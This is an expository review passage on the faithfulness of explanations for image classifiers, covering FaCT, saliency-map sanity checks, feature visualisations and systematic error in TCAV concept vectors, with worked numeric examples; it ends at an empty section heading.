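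An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because it contains the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore suggest comparing accuracy on pictures that show both concepts or neither with accuracy on pictures that show only one. They also tried giving more weight in training to the pictures that show only one. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Weighting can't be used at all if the two concepts always occur together, because no pictures show only one of them.

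### FaCT

A concept bottleneck model needs a list of concepts and thousands of labels. FaCT, from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, learns its concepts from the network's own activations with a sparse autoencoder. Unlike the autoencoders in earlier sections, this one is part of the classifier. The lower half of the network produces an activation, which the autoencoder encodes as a few active concepts out of 8,192 or 16,384. The upper half receives only the version rebuilt from those concepts, so anything the autoencoder fails to capture can't affect the predicted class.

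The remaining difficulty is to divide a logit among the concepts when several layers lie between them. FaCT uses a *B-cos network*, whose units have no constant terms. For a weight vector $\hat w$ of length one, a unit computes

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(\hat w, x)\big|^{B-1}.$$

With $B = 2$, $\hat w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and input $(4,\ 3)$, the product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. We get the same output by multiplying the input by the effective weights $0.96 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.576,\ 0.768)$, and each of the two inputs contributes 2.304. A stack of such layers also reduces to one set of effective weights for each picture. The logit of class $c$ is then an exact sum over concepts:

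$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \text{contribution}_k^c, \qquad \text{contribution}_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \tilde W_{i,j,k}\, U_{i,j,k},$$

where $U_{i,j,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\tilde W_{i,j,k}$ is its effective weight for class $c$. In one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributes 4.3% of the logit. The same arithmetic works downwards, and divides a concept's activation among the pixels.

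The effective weights change with the input, so a concept's contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it. Setting the first input in the example to 0 lowers the output by 2.688, to 1.92, although that input's contribution was 2.304. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. Removing concepts in order of contribution lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order given by either of two standard importance measures. In early layers, part of the drop came from a few concepts that are active in every picture, but the contributions still gave the better order when those concepts stayed in place.

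Adding the autoencoder lowered the B-cos network's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. This drop is small, but it doesn't include any accuracy already lost by choosing a B-cos network over an ordinary one.

### Whether FaCT's concepts make sense

An exact sum is little use if nobody can tell what the concepts are. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues created the *C²-score* to measure whether a concept picks out similar things in different pictures. They avoided human annotations because these omit many of FaCT's concepts, such as a ship's mast. For each picture $I$, they average the features that another network, DINOv2, computes across the image, giving more weight to places that the concept's heatmap marks. The result is a vector $\mathcal{E}^k(I)$ that describes what concept $k$ responded to. Its consistency is

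$$\text{Consistency}^k = \sum_{I \ne J} S^{k,I}\, S^{k,J} \cos\big(\mathcal{E}^k(I),\, \mathcal{E}^k(J)\big),$$

where $S^{k,I}$ is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on picture $I$. The C²-score is the average consistency of all concepts minus that of a made-up concept with random heatmaps. FaCT scored 0.37 in one comparison, and single channels of the B-cos network scored 0.09. A concept that always marks a ball together with the hands holding it could also score well, so the C²-score doesn't test whether "ball" is the right name.

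In the user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten pictures that most activated each concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable the concept was. They rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the B-cos channels. Each volunteer saw some concepts with heatmaps and others without. The heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and helped most with simple patterns such as upward curves. However, the plotted comparison covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts chosen for their low ratings tend to get higher ratings from a second group even without heatmaps. Every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and for 20 volunteers the correlation was strong. These ratings measure plausibility, while the argument that FaCT is faithful depends on its arithmetic.

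FaCT labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". According to the concept contributions, the confusion came from four concepts that support both classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe these as a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs. An automatic naming tool's labels matched for the ball and the jerseys, but it called the other two "rugby" and "flexible". The contributions are identical under either set of names, but a reader would draw a different conclusion about what went wrong. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful concepts need not be interpretable, and that some of theirs got low ratings.

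### A bottleneck for pictures and text

Shi and colleagues again use concepts named in advance. Their model builds on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. One concept layer scores the picture, and another scores a text, such as a class name. The model multiplies the two lists of scores concept by concept, and in its main version only the five largest products count towards the class.

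To test whether these products determine the decision, they either kept only the top concepts (sufficiency) or removed them (comprehensiveness). The random concepts used for comparison also had positive contributions. Accuracy on ImageNet was 81.7% with no concepts removed.

| Number of concepts | Only the top ones kept | Only random ones kept | Top ones removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
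| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The model nearly reaches its full accuracy with three concepts, and the pattern on CUB was similar. The last row is unsurprising, because a model that uses only five concepts should do as well with those five as with all of them. The table supports the claim that the design already guarantees, and its scores, like those for the deepfake detector, would not change if someone shuffled the concept names.

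An intervention experiment comes closer to testing the names. Shi and colleagues slightly raised the scores of the concepts that an object detector had found in each picture. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When they shuffled which score belonged to which concept, accuracy was only 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on CUB, so the names matter. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because for the training pictures the detector looked only for concepts listed under the correct class. If the concepts in the test pictures were found the same way, raising their scores also gave the model information about the correct class.

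Shi and colleagues also checked 60 of the CUB concepts directly. They gave GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, a concept's name and two unlabeled sets of pictures, one containing those that activated the concept most and the other chosen at random. It picked the high-activation set 76.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This is evidence that many of the scores are related to their names, but a "yellow belly" score that responded to yellow breasts instead could pass, since most of its top pictures would show both. Shi and colleagues say that separating a concept from its correlates needs further work. Editing the concept out of the picture, as Heidemann and colleagues did with the bills, would be a stricter test.

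## Whether an explanation that convinces people reports what the model does

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noted in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal has often guided the design of saliency methods. If a map for a bird photograph highlights the bird, or a list of concepts for zebras starts with stripes, the explanation looks right and people tend to accept it. The five views differ on how far that acceptance is evidence that the explanation reports what the model does.

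We can state the question as a ratio of probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}.$$

Suppose half of a method's explanations are faithful. If people approve 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the others, an approved explanation has a 75% chance of being faithful. If they approve 90% of both, the chance stays at 50%, so their approval is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. The workers in the caption experiment seem close to the second case. They got the right answer from saliency maps 52% of the time and were just as confident when they were wrong.

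### How edges pass for an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, without using a neural network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the network Inception v3, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar.

When a network answers "bird" and a map highlights the bird's outline, the explanation is plausible. A viewer who expects the network to have used the bird takes the map as confirmation, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here. The viewer has compared the map with the photograph and their own knowledge of birds, neither of which contains any information about the network. The same outline would have looked just as convincing if the network had relied on a branch in the photograph.

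Some saliency methods highlight edges even when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a one-layer network. Each unit applies the same small filter to its patch of the image and outputs zero if the result is negative, and the network adds up the outputs. The derivative of that sum with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are switched on.

The effect is visible in a single row of pixels. Each unit doubles the pixel to its left, adds its own pixel and subtracts the pixel to its right, so the filter is $(2,\ 1,\ -1)$. The weights are arbitrary. The table shows eight pixels from the middle of a longer row, where a dark area meets a bright one.

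| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unit switched on? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Derivative | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The derivative is 2 everywhere except next to the edge, so a map of it shows only the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when many such layers are stacked.

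Methods that multiply the gradient by the input make the digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, stand out even if the gradient is random noise. The background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero too.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues turned this concern into two tests. The first is based on the idea that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. They replaced the weights of a trained network in stages, starting at the output and continuing until none of the learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

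For the other test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same explanation of a medical scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, that explanation can't show how scans relate to diagnoses.

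| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided Backprop | No change | Map still covers most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays visible, signs are scrambled | Digit stays visible, signs change |

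Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map. The gradient and GradCAM passed. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially after label shuffling.

The maps in the last row of the table are the most relevant to human approval. On the ImageNet network, people could still make out the bird in these maps after several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when it ignored the signs of the pixel values, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when it included them. A viewer who looks only at the shape would therefore accept a map that had lost most of its information about the network.

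The verdicts depend somewhat on the similarity measure. By structural similarity, a standard score for comparing images, GradCAM's maps for Inception v3 were among the least changed, along with those of the two methods that failed.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful method must depend on the network, but doubt that these experiments identify such methods. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network presumably highlights the digit, and a random network may respond mostly to the digit too. The two maps may therefore look alike because of the image rather than the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could have the same effect.

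They describe this as confounding, since the choice of task affects both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses. Their corrected comparison for a picture $x$ averages over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The 2018 test corresponds to using only the natural task.

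They then designed tasks where a trained network should use parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained the network to classify each picture as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle next to some digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. A third task used pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop's maps for the trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones. In the espresso and baboon pairs, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

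So Guided Backprop does not ignore the network altogether, and reading the 2018 result that way is too harsh. But the corrected test is much easier to pass. A method whose maps never change on ordinary photographs can get a nonzero $\Lambda$ from a single artificial task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge this and worry that the requirement is too weak to separate the existing methods. Someone inspecting an ordinary ImageNet classifier still can't learn much from a map that would look the same for a random network, even if the map happens to be correct.

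### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the output score layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, did badly in the test that randomised the model's weights. But replacing the regions these methods marked as most important with blurred patches lowered the class score more than replacing the regions marked by the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients.

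One cause is the similarity score. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the maps before and after randomisation, structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, a covariance of 0.8 gives about 0.80 and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise statistically, which may be part of the reason the plain gradient does so well.

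The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomised everything above layer 12. Lakes and grass stayed irrelevant, while faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

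Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues prove this for two equally large groups of activations with random weights, where one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly alter the output. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. If a network changes only a little, an explanation that changes completely would misrepresent it.

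Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but can't rank the methods that pass. They suggest either measuring change only in parts of the picture to which the lower layers respond, or leaving out the contribution that passes through the skip connections. They concede that the first repair is hard to define formally and that the second depends on the architecture, so the test would lose the generality that made it attractive. Randomising from the bottom up might also work better, since it removes the strong activations.

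I think the critics are right about rankings, but a complete failure is still informative. Neither criticism justifies trusting a map just because it outlines the object.

### What a maximising picture leaves out

Feature visualisations, the artificial pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit, can be just as persuasive. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that somebody who controls a network can make its visualisations show arbitrary patterns while barely changing its behaviour on natural pictures. They conclude that an auditor can't rely on visualisations of a network somebody else trained.

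Most networks have no such saboteur, so they also tested an ordinary one. They took Inception V1 and made visualisations for the units that represent its classes. A good picture of "cat" should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. For each layer they computed

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}},$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average rank correlation between activations for two photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{different}}$ is the correlation for photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class. If these were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the result would be 0.1. Through the first two thirds of the layers the result was close to zero, so a cat visualisation resembled cat photographs about as little as photographs of airplanes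 or pizza did. Similarity rose in the last third.

A mismatch in the earliest layers may be harmless, since a visualisation need not have natural colours or textures. It is a bigger problem in the middle layers, where researchers say that units respond to parts of objects. The test covered one network and one visualisation technique, and Geirhos and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

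They also proved that no technique of this kind can remove the problem. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1 as stripes become more pronounced. Unit A jumps to 0.9 at the first hint of stripes, while unit B stays below 0.1 until the stripes are almost perfect. The two units can share the same maximising picture and the same minimising picture, although they respond very differently to nearly every photograph. Someone who knows only the two extremes can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule guarantees a smaller error, even for units whose activation only rises as each input increases. Better guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

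This statement concerns the worst case. In the trial by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic pictures helped people choose the more activating photograph 82% of the time, so the pictures carry information about extreme activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining the pictures with real photographs. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because others have shown how to manipulate a unit's top-ranked photographs.

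### Concepts that look right

Concept explanations also give the viewer a name to recognise. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that some neurons in the language model BERT looked interpretable when people examined the inputs that activated them most in one dataset, but seemed to do something completely different in another. The paper proposes sanity checks for evaluations of neuron descriptions, modelled on those of Adebayo and colleagues.

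For TCAV, the equivalent check would be to randomise the classifier's weights, fit the CAV again and see whether the score changes. Testing only whether a linear classifier can still separate striped pictures from the rest would not be enough, because even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the image and may yield a usable CAV for "striped".

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a partial test of this kind on images, comparing trained autoencoders with random ones of the same design on four layers of CLIP. In two of the layers, some of the trained entries showed clearer concepts. In the other two, many remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random baseline was "not always sharp". But CLIP itself was trained, so even the random autoencoders received activations containing learned information. The experiment therefore casts doubt on what training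 the autoencoder adds, but doesn't show how convincing the concepts from an untrained vision network would be. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did test transformers with random weights, and its title states the result.

Developers sometimes report that explanations that convince people are also faithful to the model. Elisha and colleagues, for example, conclude that ConEx explanations are both meaningful to people and faithful. ConEx ranked first on both measures, but the order of the other methods depends on which measure is used. The table shows the results of their human trial and a measure of faithfulness, the insertion score for concepts on the vision transformer ViT-B (higher is better).

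| Method | People chose the matching concept | People found the concept recognisable | Concept insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 35.3 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 33.2 |
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 31.0 |

The three methods rank in the same order on recognisability as on the insertion score, but ACE scores well ahead of MCD on the matching task. The insertion ranking was the same on all five networks tested. Three methods are too few to say much about a correlation, and a ranking of methods doesn't show whether people can tell which of a single method's explanations are unfaithful.

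### Faithfulness one concept at a time

*ConceptSMILE*, from July 2026, audited how two programs report individual concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). MedSAM outlines these structures, and Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can read images, answers a fixed set of questions about them. The researchers took ten photographs from each of four collections, divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of regions per photograph.

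The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much a perturbation affects the evidence for a concept and how much it changes the program's response to that concept. A score near 1 means the response changes most when the relevant evidence disappears.

| Collection | Lesions: MedSAM | Lesions: language model | Vessels: MedSAM | Vessels: language model | Optic disc: MedSAM | Optic disc: language model |
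|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRF | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| APTOS | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ODIR | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| IDRiD | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

In every collection, MedSAM did better on lesions and the optic disc, and the language model did better on vessels. Only seven of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, including all four for the language model's vessels. A doctor would find "blood vessels" an equally sensible concept whichever program reported it, so the doctor couldn't tell from the name whether the correlation was 0.13 or 0.58.

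The same study measured how well the regions that mattered for a concept matched clinically meaningful parts of the retina, which is close to asking whether a doctor would approve of them. On IDRiD, this score was 0.76 for MedSAM's vessels and 0.51 for the language model's, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet the language model had the higher faithfulness. Across the three concepts on ODIR and IDRiD, the program that matched the clinical evidence better was the less faithful one in five of six comparisons. (The published figures for the language model on the other two collections repeat numbers from a different table, so we can't use them.)

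These results come from only forty photographs, and the black patches used to alter them look unnatural on a retina. Neither program made a diagnosis here, so we can't use the scores to judge whether any diagnosis depended on the concepts. *ConceptSMILE* also says that its correlations don't prove causation. Still, the results don't support the idea that explanations matching clinical expectations are more likely to be faithful.

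### When approval would be evidence

People are the right judges of whether they can understand a concept, and they can also show that a name for it is wrong. In the survey for FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave volunteers the example of a concept that looks like "black" until one notices that the highlighting covers only part of the black area. But these judgements don't depend on how the classifier uses the concept. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore lists interpretability as one of three requirements, alongside testability in controlled experiments and the ability to intervene in the model's behaviour.

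An overall correlation between approval and faithfulness would not be enough to show that approval is evidence of faithfulness. Suppose 80 of 100 basketball classifiers rely on the ball and 20 on the jerseys. An explanation method tosses a coin to decide which to name, and people approve only when it names the ball. On average, 80% of the approved explanations would be correct, compared with 20% of the others, even though the method never examines the classifiers.

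| The network relies on | The explanation names | Cases | Faithful? | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Ball | Jerseys | 40 | No | No |
| Jerseys | Ball | 10 | No | Yes |
| Jerseys | Jerseys | 10 | Yes | No |

People approve 80% of the faithful explanations and 20% of the unfaithful ones, an apparently excellent result that comes only from their expectation that a basketball classifier relies on the ball. For the 20 networks that rely on jerseys, which are the ones an engineer needs to find, they approve every false explanation and reject every true one.

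One could try to train networks to use the features that people expect. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) trained vision networks to imitate human explanations as well as to predict labels, and the networks' accuracy rose. If such networks really use the expected features, plausible explanations of them will be right more often. But this training might also teach a network to produce human-looking explanations without changing what it relies on, so researchers would have to check this with planted cues.

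A convincing test of an explanation method would use networks that rely on known but unexpected cues. Researchers would show people a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of each network, without saying which is which or what the network relies on. If people consistently preferred the faithful explanation, even when it named an unexpected cue such as jerseys, plausibility would be a guide to faithfulness for that method, at least for cues of that kind. The trial with dog breed classifiers and planted cues came closest to this test, but its participants rated the classifier, not the explanation.

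## Whether an explanation that stays the same can still be wrong

A faulty bathroom scale may read two kilos too high every morning. Averaging ten readings removes the small fluctuations between them, but not the fault. A TCAV score can go wrong in both ways. Let $T$ be the score from one run and $\theta$ the score that the concept's true direction would give. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\theta)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[T]-\theta\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(T).$$

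The last term is the *random error*, which shrinks when the analyst averages over more samples. The term before it is the square of the *systematic error*, which is the same in every run. An analyst can estimate the random error by repeating the analysis, but can't calculate the systematic error without knowing $\theta$. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, but the CAV may still converge to a direction other than the concept's.

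### Stripes that always come with grass

Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, the amount of stripes and the amount of grass in the picture. An analyst collects striped pictures from a wildlife website. They all show grass too, so their activations are close to $(1, 1)$. The random pictures used for comparison have neither, so theirs are close to $(0, 0)$. The CAV for "striped" therefore points along $(1, 1)$, or $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ when scaled to length one.

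The classifier recognises zebras by the grass alone. Its zebra logit rises with the amount of grass and ignores stripes, so the gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every image. The concept sensitivity is

$$0.71 \times 0 + 0.71 \times 1 = 0.71$$

on every zebra picture, and the TCAV score is 1.0. A new batch of random pictures may tilt the CAV to $(0.68,\ 0.73)$ or $(0.73,\ 0.68)$, but its grass component stays positive and the score stays at 1.0. Since every run gives the same score, well above 0.5, the concept passes the significance test. The analyst concludes that stripes matter to the classifier, which is false. Along the true direction of stripes, $(1, 0)$, the sensitivity is zero.

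Collecting new striped pictures from the same website wouldn't help, because they would show grass too. Comparing retrained networks, as MeGe and ReCo do, wouldn't help either if every new network also relied on grass.

Much less grass would still cause the error. Suppose the CAV's grass component is only 0.1, with a standard error of 0.1. It is then positive in about 84% of runs, which each give a score of 1.0. The others give 0, so the average is 0.84. With 25 times as many random pictures, the standard error falls to 0.02 and practically every run gives 1.0, so the extra data makes the false result more consistent.

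### How much of a CAV is background

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a CAV can perform when trained without any examples of its concept. They trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50 activations to separate 50 pictures with horses from 50 without. They ran it on more pictures without horses and kept 50 that it misclassified as containing horses. They then trained a second linear classifier to separate those 50 from ordinary pictures, so its training data contained no horses.

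They repeated this for 148 kinds of object. On new pictures, half of which showed the object, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time, and those trained without any pictures of the object were right 74% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for an object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". An analyst who checks a CAV only by its accuracy could easily accept one trained without any examples of the concept.

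The background doesn't account for all of this. A cow might fool the horse classifier because of its legs, which are much closer to the concept of a horse than the field is. The similarity of 0.62 is also partly a result of the method, because the second classifier was trained on pictures selected using the first. But when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated pictures to match the ordinary CAVs, the horses appeared with grass or hay and the cars with roads. These pictures looked much the same for CAVs trained on different numbers of examples.

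Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with the concepts "beard" and "necktie" in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The two often appear together in pictures of men, and their CAVs resemble each other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the risk is considerable because activations have many dimensions.

The closest real match to the grass example is an experiment in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). They generated pictures of small coloured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high, although the class did not depend on colour.

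The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red. But anything red in those pictures was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence and still recognised the triangles in other colours. Recolouring the red triangles and checking whether the logit changed would show whether it did.

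### Separating pictures or finding a direction

The usual way to compute a CAV can itself cause a systematic error. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, which may differ from the direction activations move when the concept is added to a picture. *Navigating Neural Space* calls anything unrelated to the concept a *distractor*, and shows that training adjusts the classifier's weights to cancel distractors.

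Suppose the first number in an activation measures stripes plus brightness, and the second measures brightness alone. Two pictures without stripes, one dark and one bright, have activations $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$. Two striped ones have $(1,0)$ and $(4,3)$. Subtracting the second number from the first separates the sets perfectly, so the classifier with the widest gap between them has the CAV $(0.71,\ -0.71)$. But adding stripes changes only the first number, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. If the network's gradient is $(1,2)$, the true sensitivity is 1, while the CAV gives −0.71. The analyst would conclude in every run that stripes count against the class.

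*Navigating Neural Space* recommends using the difference between the two sets' average activations instead. Here that gives $(2.5,\ 1.5) - (1.5,\ 1.5) = (1,0)$, which is correct because brightness is equally common in both sets. The table adds two cases with grass, where stripes and grass again have separate coordinates. The true direction of stripes is $(1,0)$ in all three cases.

| Probe pictures | CAV from a classifier | CAV from the averages |
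|---|---|---|
| Brightness varies equally in both sets | (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) |
| Grass in 9 of 10 striped pictures and 1 of 10 others | (1, 0) | (0.78, 0.62) |
| Grass in every striped picture and no others | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

In the second row, the few exceptions let the classifier separate stripes from grass, but the averages still mix them. In the last row there are no exceptions, and both methods fail.

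The experiments in *Navigating Neural Space* used planted concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. The difference between the activations with and without the concept could then serve as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's direction was, although the classifier separated the pictures better.

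The team also trained networks to stop using the direction of the timestamp, which should work only if the direction is right. When every test picture had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before this correction, 37% after it with the best classifier's CAV, and 69% with the CAV from the averages. For a vision transformer, the figures were 67%, 72% and 73%, so the choice of CAV hardly mattered. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found the two kinds of CAV surprisingly similar in their network. The team leaves correlated concepts to future work, so its method does not solve the problem in the grass example.

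### The same classifier with another probe dataset

An analyst can look for systematic error by using concept pictures from a different source. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues did this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) for a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They used two parts of the Broden collection, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), as probe datasets. Their simplest explanation was a weighted sum of concept labels, fitted to reproduce the network's answers. These are the concepts with the largest weights for three scenes.

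| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

They also used NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Sixty of 123 neurons got very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

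The TCAV comparison covered 32 concepts, with one CAV for each concept from ADE20k and another from Pascal. Each CAV recognised its concept well in its own dataset. The average AUC, which is the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

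Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the datasets have different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Random error can also lower the similarity, since two noisy estimates of the same direction may differ a lot when activations have hundreds of entries. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the difference is random.

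They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. This keeps the analyst from testing the network on unfamiliar scenes, but it also preserves that data's correlations. If nearly all the striped animals in the training data stand on grass, those in the probe dataset will too.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bedroom" in terms of "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this for many concepts, so they measured how easily a linear model could learn each concept from a network's activations. They used normalised average precision, which is high when the model ranks pictures with the concept above the rest, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

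The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scenes. For the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten scenes examined, at least one of the top five concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

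Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This seems too strict, because a network can combine several unreliable cues. Suppose it has five concept detectors, each right about the room 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the network takes a majority vote, it is right 84% of the time, and an explanation that names all five detectors is correct. A concept that is hard to learn is still a reason for suspicion. A CAV for "screen door" that rarely finds screen doors may have learned to recognise bathrooms, and its high score for "bathroom" would then be stable but meaningless.

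### How many concepts people can use

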